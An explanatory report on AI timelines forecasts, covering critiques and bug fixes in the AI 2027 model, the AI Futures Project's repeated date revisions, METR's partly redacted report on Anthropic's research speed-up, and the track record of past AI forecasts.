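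Lifland meant to interpolate the *extra* speed from AI, which rises from 10% at the start to 750% at the end. The geometric mean of the two is 87%, so the multiplier halfway should be 1.87. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 3.06 halfway and far overstates AI's help in the middle years. Fixing this bug moves the median of method 1 nine months later.

Before the bug was fixed, titotal found that the superexponential curve, combined with the speed-up, fit METR's historical data badly. With the fix, it fits much better, while the exponential curve fits the oldest models worse. The team says the improved fit is largely luck, because nobody had tested the model on past data before publication.

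Comments from another critic, Peter Johnson, led Lifland to make larger changes. He accounted properly for diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months to the median of method 1 and 8 months to that of method 2. He also made superexponential growth more likely to begin as horizons lengthen, which added another five months to method 1. titotal thought this later start to superexponential growth was even harder to justify.

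| Method 1, Lifland's inputs | Median |
|---|---|
| As published, April 2025 | August 2027 |
| After the May 2025 update | February 2029 |
| After also fixing the speed-up bug | November 2029 |

The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Method 1 had originally implied that the coder would more likely than not arrive by then. The new figure no longer supports that, but it still supports the claim that 2027 was plausible. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a programme that rewards people for finding errors.

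Faults in method 2 also shift the date, some making it earlier and others later. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed faster doublings once AI had matched the best humans on RE-Bench, even in the exponential case, where doubling times should not change. The team agreed that this was a poor approach but thought it had little effect. Lifland's estimate for large codebases assumed three-month doublings, although doubling times in the superexponential version would already have fallen to 1.2 months. Correcting that would make the date slightly earlier.

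The team itself found another mistake, in the estimate for cost and speed. Lifland had published a median of 6.9 months, but his corrected calculation gives 0.7 years (about 8 months) or 1.9 years, depending on the data.

### Errors of presentation

Other criticisms concern what readers were led to believe about the forecast, and addressing them would not change its date. In method 2, Lifland and Jurkovic showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that reached the level of the best humans in 2026. The simulation did not use that curve. It used a range of dates supplied by each forecaster, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

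The curve was a weak guide in any case. It levels off at a maximum score, which the forecasters guessed was around 2.0, well above the best human's 1.5. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the fit showed AI already close to it. The team defended using judgement but accepted that it should have explained the connection better. It also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and blamed a lack of time.

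titotal's most serious complaint about presentation was that the team had published a "false graph". It accompanied the scenario and showed METR's measurements on a curve rising towards the superhuman coder, with a caption stating that each doubling got 15% easier. The simulation used 10%, and in fact the curve had not come from the simulation. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo later plotted new models on versions of it and presented the match as modest support for their forecast.

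The AI Futures Project apologised. It had meant the curve as a simplified picture of the scenario, and Lifland had run out of time to replace it with a real run of the model. The team later found that another bug in the plotting code had made even the 15% wrong. It argued that the mistaken curve had understated its case. The curve rose faster in 2025 than typical runs that reach the superhuman coder in March 2027, so new models that matched it were ahead of those runs. The argument is right about the direction of the evidence, but the curve was drawn separately from the model, so matching it could not show that the model worked.

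A related disagreement is about the word "exponential". Even the exponential version grows faster than exponentially in calendar time, because the research speed-up applies to every version. The team added a note explaining this.

titotal also thought that the graphs and code gave an impression of rigour that the evidence did not justify. On its front page, the AI Futures Project had described the scenario as "informed by" trends, wargames and expert feedback, which is accurate. The timelines forecast had no comparable warning until December 2025, when the team added that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

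### Other curves through the same points

METR's data at the time covered only 11 models, and many curves fit 11 points. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters. One was the superexponential formula without the research speed-up, and the other accelerated more gently. The two matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

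titotal then drew six curves, each of which someone could defend by emphasising some measurements and discounting others:

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Method 1, superexponential, Jurkovic's medians | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
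| Gentler acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The first two have since failed. METR's 50% horizon of about a work week in September 2026 suggests an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, while both curves had passed 240 hours by the middle of that year. The other four remain possible.

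The team agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited the team's own blog. It argues that forecasters cannot choose between the curves from data alone, so they have to rely on arguments about how AI progress works. To titotal, this is a reason to distrust any precise date. Method 1 has about nine adjustable inputs and method 2 adds roughly five more, so a forecaster can reach almost any date with values that each seem reasonable. The team replied that forecasters who leave a factor out only end up adjusting for it later by intuition, which nobody else can inspect.

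### The case for publishing it anyway

titotal had no objection to rough models as an exercise, but did object to people making life decisions based on this one. The critique recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and offers no alternative forecast.

The AI Futures Project answered that people have to rely on some forecast, and that ignoring the question amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. Law school, for example, has large costs now and benefits spread over a career, so anyone deciding whether to start it is assuming something about when AI will be able to do legal work. Lifland thinks that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. He compares the scenario to military wargames about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script.

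*The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a third party's reply to the critique, takes a similar position. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. The reply praises titotal's technical work but finds the critique's philosophical conclusions overconfident.

Lifland's argument is a good reason to make a forecast, but it does not settle how much weight to give this one. The law student needs a rough estimate of the chance that AGI arrives within a few years. The model's probability for the end of 2027 fell from 55% to 30% after corrections, but it can still help with that decision if the student knows that equally large corrections could follow.

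The team also wanted other people to be able to find mistakes. Zvi remarked more bluntly that the way to get thoughtful critiques is to post the wrong answer at length on the internet. For example, titotal found the nine-month bug because the team had published the code. Lifland's written description of the speed-up was too vague to reveal it.

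## Why have the AI 2027 authors kept revising their dates, and can outsiders check the reasons?

The AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts three times since. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates moved later with the new model and earlier with each revision after that.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
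| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

(The April 2026 post gives Lifland's previous date as early 2032, not the middle of that year.)

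The automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder of 2025, and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes after both. Lifland's change from 2032 for the coder to 2027 for the researcher is therefore a shift of more than five years. In November Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

An assumption behind the dates changed too. The AI Futures Project admits that before August 2026 it had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its documentation implied that they did, but some authors assumed that they did not. Since August, every date has been conditional on no deliberate slowdown. That change alone could make a published date earlier, even if its author's view of the technology stayed the same.

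### December 2025: a new model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines the team's forecast of automated coding with a forecast of what happens afterwards. Like the simpler of the two *AI 2027* methods, it starts by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, but it plots horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time. A shortage of chips therefore delays the forecast date, and help from AI brings it forward.

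Next, AI improves its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with the SAR, whose taste matches the top human researcher's. AI then improves itself without needing human researchers, and may eventually become superintelligent.

The speed of the final stage depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the last. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings took only 3.2 times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, when research taste is the only thing that improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, and ten take 26 times as long as the first. Growth in computing power shortens these times, and in 38% of simulations the doublings still speed up.

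The new model also gave a much later date for automated coding. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one puts it in December 2031. The team attributes the five years to these changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
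| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

The biggest change partly corrected the old model's neglect of diminishing returns in software research. Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from new measurements, which showed that horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. Most of the delay came from rebuilding the model, as the team acknowledges.

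Lifland's own forecast moved only about half as much, because he had already added time to the old model's result to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. In December he wrote that his 2030 date now looked better than the model's. He made a similar but smaller adjustment to the new model, which gave late 2030 for the automated coder.

Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the range around it. He also reported that his date for an automated coder would move five years later, to 2034, if the horizon curve were exponential instead of superexponential.

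### April 2026: faster doublings and a lower threshold

Three months later, both forecasters had moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project gave four main reasons. METR had enlarged its task suite and measured new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

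The first two reasons rest on new data. Anyone can refit METR's published results, though deciding how heavily to weight recent models takes judgement. Kokotajlo's new threshold is a personal impression. He divided the old one by three, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so up to a third of his revision may come from this change. Lifland revised his forecast by about as much, and the post mentions no such change to his threshold.

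### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

By August the team was looking for alternatives to the time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. It added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, and each author chose weights for all three.

The authors gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team extrapolates the amount above 1:

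time to automated coder = log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)) × doubling time

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder |
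|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4, as in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.04, roughly his lower bound | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

The full model usually gives earlier dates than this formula, because it lets AI speed up its own development.

The evidence for present uplift is poor. Kokotajlo's lower bound comes from a METR study that measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported a geometric mean of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

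Kokotajlo's doubling time is based on two surveys at Anthropic. In September 2025, the median uplift among 30 of the heaviest users of its coding tool was 1.25. Seven months later, a survey about a newer model found a mean of 4. Taken literally, these answers imply a doubling time of about two months. The team lengthened it to 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. He argues that exaggeration by staff would affect the growth rate only if the exaggeration had grown worse. But the two surveys used different samples and averages, so the comparison is weak even if staff exaggerated equally in both.

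METR is wary of surveys of this kind. Publishing its own survey of AI users in May, METR (2026) called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, noting that people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people struggle to estimate their own speed-up.

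Estimating productivity from the amount of code written avoids relying on self-reports but requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output if each line of code was as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

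The other new anchor is revenue. The team fits a curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of benchmark performance. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold with each 15-point gain, which takes about a year. Each author then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

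The authors expected slower revenue growth of 5–7 times a year. At those rates a tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year and made up a rising share of the total. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies devote to customers.

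Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the same model converts each method's target into a date using the same projections of computing power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's result when he set his uplift inputs.

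According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's 10% to 90% range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. Their medians had each moved about half a year earlier since April. The model had changed to use new anchors, but most of the inputs were judgements. Kokotajlo also moved the model's date a month earlier because he thought events were following the *AI 2027* scenario at about 75% of its speed.

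### November 2026: METR's report on Anthropic

The November forecasts relied on a new kind of evidence, METR's study of internal data at Anthropic. METR's staff examined the data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its report on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project responded five days later. Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest single reason for their new dates.

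METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

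METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the present acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses how uncertain that share is. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely does research on its own. METR found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

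METR also listed ways its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But further automation of research could already be pushing the pace above METR's estimate.

Anthropic's recent figures were lower than METR's 1.9. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi, and its card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The figures are statistically compatible, since METR's interval starts at 1.5, but a reader would draw a different conclusion from each about whether progress has doubled.

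Staff surveys gave far larger numbers. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, The Indian Express reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff do. For example, AI may make experiments quicker to write, but the company still has to wait for computers to run them.

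### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. That puts the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August they had estimated that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Applying the same 80% share to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4, so much of the surprise depends on the middle of METR's range being right.

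The team then forecast the SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
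| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out the effect of further automation, so the team thinks they may be too slow. The method based on staff reports could also be too fast, because staff may exaggerate. The agreement between methods again looks stronger than it is, since most rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, surveys or ratings.

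A further problem with the earliest date is that it uses only the simulation runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three authors', gave less than a 4% chance of that acceleration, so this method discards more than 96% of his runs and assumes that the rest describe the future correctly. But such a surprising result is also evidence against the model.

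Suppose someone had been 80% confident in the model, which gave the result a 4% chance, and 20% confident in a rival model that gave it a 40% chance (the 80%, 20% and 40% are invented). After seeing the result, their confidence in the model should fall to 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.08), or about 29%, so they should base their date mostly on the rival. The team looked for explanations of the model's failure, including changes to its inputs and structure, but reached no strong conclusions. It considered the subject too urgent to wait, and thought any modelling errors were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

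A sceptic could also read the recent progress as a single jump instead of a lasting increase in speed. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, then gains an extra 10 points once. That year's rise of 25 points is about 1.7 times the usual rate, but the next year's rise could return to 15. Zvi considers this a valid reading of the public models, with Claude Mythos as the jump, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they show the faster growth continuing.

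Zvi Mowshowitz believes the acceleration is real but finds the new forecasts too confident. In a later post, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date by a lot.

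### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, describe its access and say where its findings depended on the removed material. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

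Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is dangerous. But it also means that Anthropic is least willing to publish the evidence most useful for testing the forecast.

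Readers have some grounds for trusting METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. METR had also seen a private version of that report. In its review of Anthropic's February report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

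That doesn't amount to an independent check, because outsiders can see how the unreleased models scored on the index but cannot run the tests again. METR's own staff disagreed about what the evidence meant, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and outsiders cannot judge who was right. A forecaster who relies on METR's report can show every step from the 1.7-fold figure to a date in 2027, but readers still have to take the figure itself largely on trust.

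Private evidence had also influenced the earlier updates, though less. In December 2025 Kokotajlo cited private information that he thought pointed to earlier dates. In April the team gave some weight to private conversations with company researchers, and in August it used Greenblatt's private estimate. Readers can replace any of the model's inputs on the website, so they can at least see how much a disputed number affects the forecast.

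### Could readers have predicted the revisions?

A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project's assessment of its scenario, asked whether readers should expect to see big changes in the dates coming "a mile away". They should not if the forecaster is consistent, because anyone who expects to raise a probability next month already has a reason to raise it today. A forecaster's current probability for an event should therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely they are to give each one.

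This rule applies to probabilities but not to medians, so a consistent forecaster can have a median that usually moves in one direction. Suppose that at the start of 2027 someone gives a milestone a 4% chance of arriving that year and a 28% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls to 24 ÷ 96, or 25%. The average across the two outcomes is still 28% (0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 25%). But the median date will very probably move later, simply because an early year has passed.

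The *AI 2027* authors have revised their dates too few times for anyone to learn much from the direction of the changes. They have moved their dates earlier three times in a row, but three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The authors also share a model and most of their data, so agreement between their revisions is little extra evidence.

Probabilities for a fixed date are a better test. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027. In August 2026 he gave almost exactly the same chance, although his median had moved two and a half years earlier. If his August probability rose evenly between his 10% and 50% dates, it implied about an 18% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027. By November he thought even the SAR, a later milestone, was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027.

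A consistent forecaster could jump from 18% to above 50% in three months, even though the change looks erratic. When a consistent forecaster reaches 50%, the event must go on to happen at least half the time. A forecaster starting at 18% could therefore reach 50% up to 36% of the time, since reaching it more often would put the event's probability above 18%. Repeated jumps of this size, followed by reversals, would be much stronger evidence that something was wrong than a single jump.

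A forecaster who expects, on average, to move a date earlier should move it at once. The clearest apparent breach of this rule is a statement by Kokotajlo, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, that he had private information favouring shorter timelines and expected his next update to go in that direction. By April his median was about a year and a half earlier. He could have been consistent if he thought a small shift to an earlier date was likely and a large shift to a later date was possible, but he did not say that. When the team gave its reasons in April, it did not say whether the private information had affected his date.

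Zvi argues that forecasters who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. This is easier to argue in hindsight. By Zvi's own account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, though both follow the subject closely and had the same public statements available.

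Kokotajlo also said in December what would change his timelines. He would shorten them if benchmark trends held steady or accelerated, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would also count towards shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less towards longer ones. METR's time horizons kept growing quickly, revenue grew at well above the fourfold rate early in the year, and he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would.

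## How accurate have dated AI forecasts been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2030 or 2050, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Forecasters have also made many shorter-range predictions about test scores, company revenue and jobs, which are easier to check.

### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which only these 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

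Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. He used the midpoint for a range, the 50% date if the predictor gave one, and the median for a group of experts. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he kept that date. He also had to decide whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

Experts disagreed widely, often by 50 years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, a range that covered 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

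In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, and the same as past predictions that had failed. AI Impacts later traced the comparison with non-experts to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they thought showed expertise recorded the method behind each prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

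Armstrong then compared the predictions by the predictor's field:

| Predictors | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI seem to have expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, though the groups compared are small. The difference may reflect who enters the field more than what they know. AI Impacts notes that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that early dates are more likely to be published.

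Informal predictions like these can't show what researchers as a whole believed, because nobody drew a sample. Armstrong's coding gives a survey of many experts the same weight as one journalist's guess. It also reduces each prediction to a year, which discards any uncertainty the predictor expressed, so the data can't be used to check calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often such events occur.

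The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, whatever its reasoning. If someone predicts every year that AGI is 20 years away, each prediction will be wrong until the one made 20 years before AGI arrives.

The later AI Impacts surveys give some evidence on whether researchers are still saying "20 years" out of habit. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years ahead in the 2016 survey and 18 years ahead in December 2024, which is within the range popular in older forecasts. But a habit of saying "20 years" would move the date later as time passes, and respondents moved it 19 years earlier. Habit can't explain that change, though it may affect where the date settles.

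### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story covering each year from 2022 to 2026. When *AI 2027* came out, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the essay's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions about the first three years and marked them:

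| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

Just over half of Kokotajlo's forecasts were fully right, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. One of the best was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok-2, a large model trained that year, used about 3 × 10²⁵. Two of the worst were that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that the chip shortage would ease. The person who graded the forecasts thought Kokotajlo had done better on technical questions than on social ones and had somewhat underestimated what AI would be able to do.

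These marks are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland. Some of the predictions, such as "The hype is building", can barely be graded.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's essay with him. Kokotajlo had expected developers to lose interest by 2025 in making models bigger and to have them work longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of AI agents that check each other's work. This is close to what happened. He had also expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

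His biggest error was expecting AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split political groups onto separate versions of the internet. He also thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. And he expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did.

Kokotajlo was asked how much this record should raise trust in *AI 2027*, and answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological changes, including AI that rapidly improves itself. He also felt he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

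That assessment is fair, but one successful essay is a small sample. People probably graded it because it already looked accurate, and an equally detailed story from 2021 that turned out wrong would have attracted less attention.

### *AI 2027* and the events of 2025

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gave each numerical prediction a "pace", where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The team grouped the 15 predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave a pace between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. It summarised this as roughly 65%.

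Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team thought these figures less informative because seven of the 15 concern computing power, and it is more unsure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. That's a sensible reason, but the choice matters. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the time since April 2025 to fit each pace gives:

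| Pace | Start of this period | End |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (by category) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% (mean of individual predictions) | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% (median of individual predictions) | April 2027 | July 2028 |

The team's own dates, assuming a 65% pace, were late 2027 to mid-2029. They became mid-2028 to mid-2030 once the team allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. In July 2026 the team added a note that the pace was "more like 75%".

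Individual results were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the April 2025 model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, and at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the team's original graph.

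The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. A member of the team said in a comment on Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025, so the grade reflects a wrong starting point more than slow growth.

Assessments of the same forecast can differ even when they use similar evidence. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The AI Futures Project called progress "surprisingly slow" because the best actual score was 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the prediction "remarkably close", citing a score of 82% in late September. The starting score was 72%, so the scenario had predicted a gain of 13 points. Reaching 74.5% achieved about a fifth of that gain, and reaching 82% achieved about three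 quarters. The two assessments also give different August scores for the same model, 74.5% and 80%, probably because they used results from different test set-ups.

Self-grading adds to this problem, because forecasters decide which of their own statements count, how to combine them and how to read the vague ones. The AI Futures Project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, but it admitted that its description of how companies train chatbots was already true when it published the scenario. A reader asked on the project's blog when two of the scenario's fictional models were supposed to have come out, because the website and a graph seemed to show different dates.

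On the other hand, the team did not lead with the 84% figure, as it would have if it mainly wanted to look good. It also published every grade in a spreadsheet and reported some clear misses. For example, it had put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, and now thinks the leading American companies are within two months of each other.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The best evidence comes from forecasts that people recorded as probabilities in advance and that someone else scored. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what then happened in AI:

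| Result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all of them happening. But language models drove all four, so underestimating those models could by itself account for most of the surprise.

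The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored these rules, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

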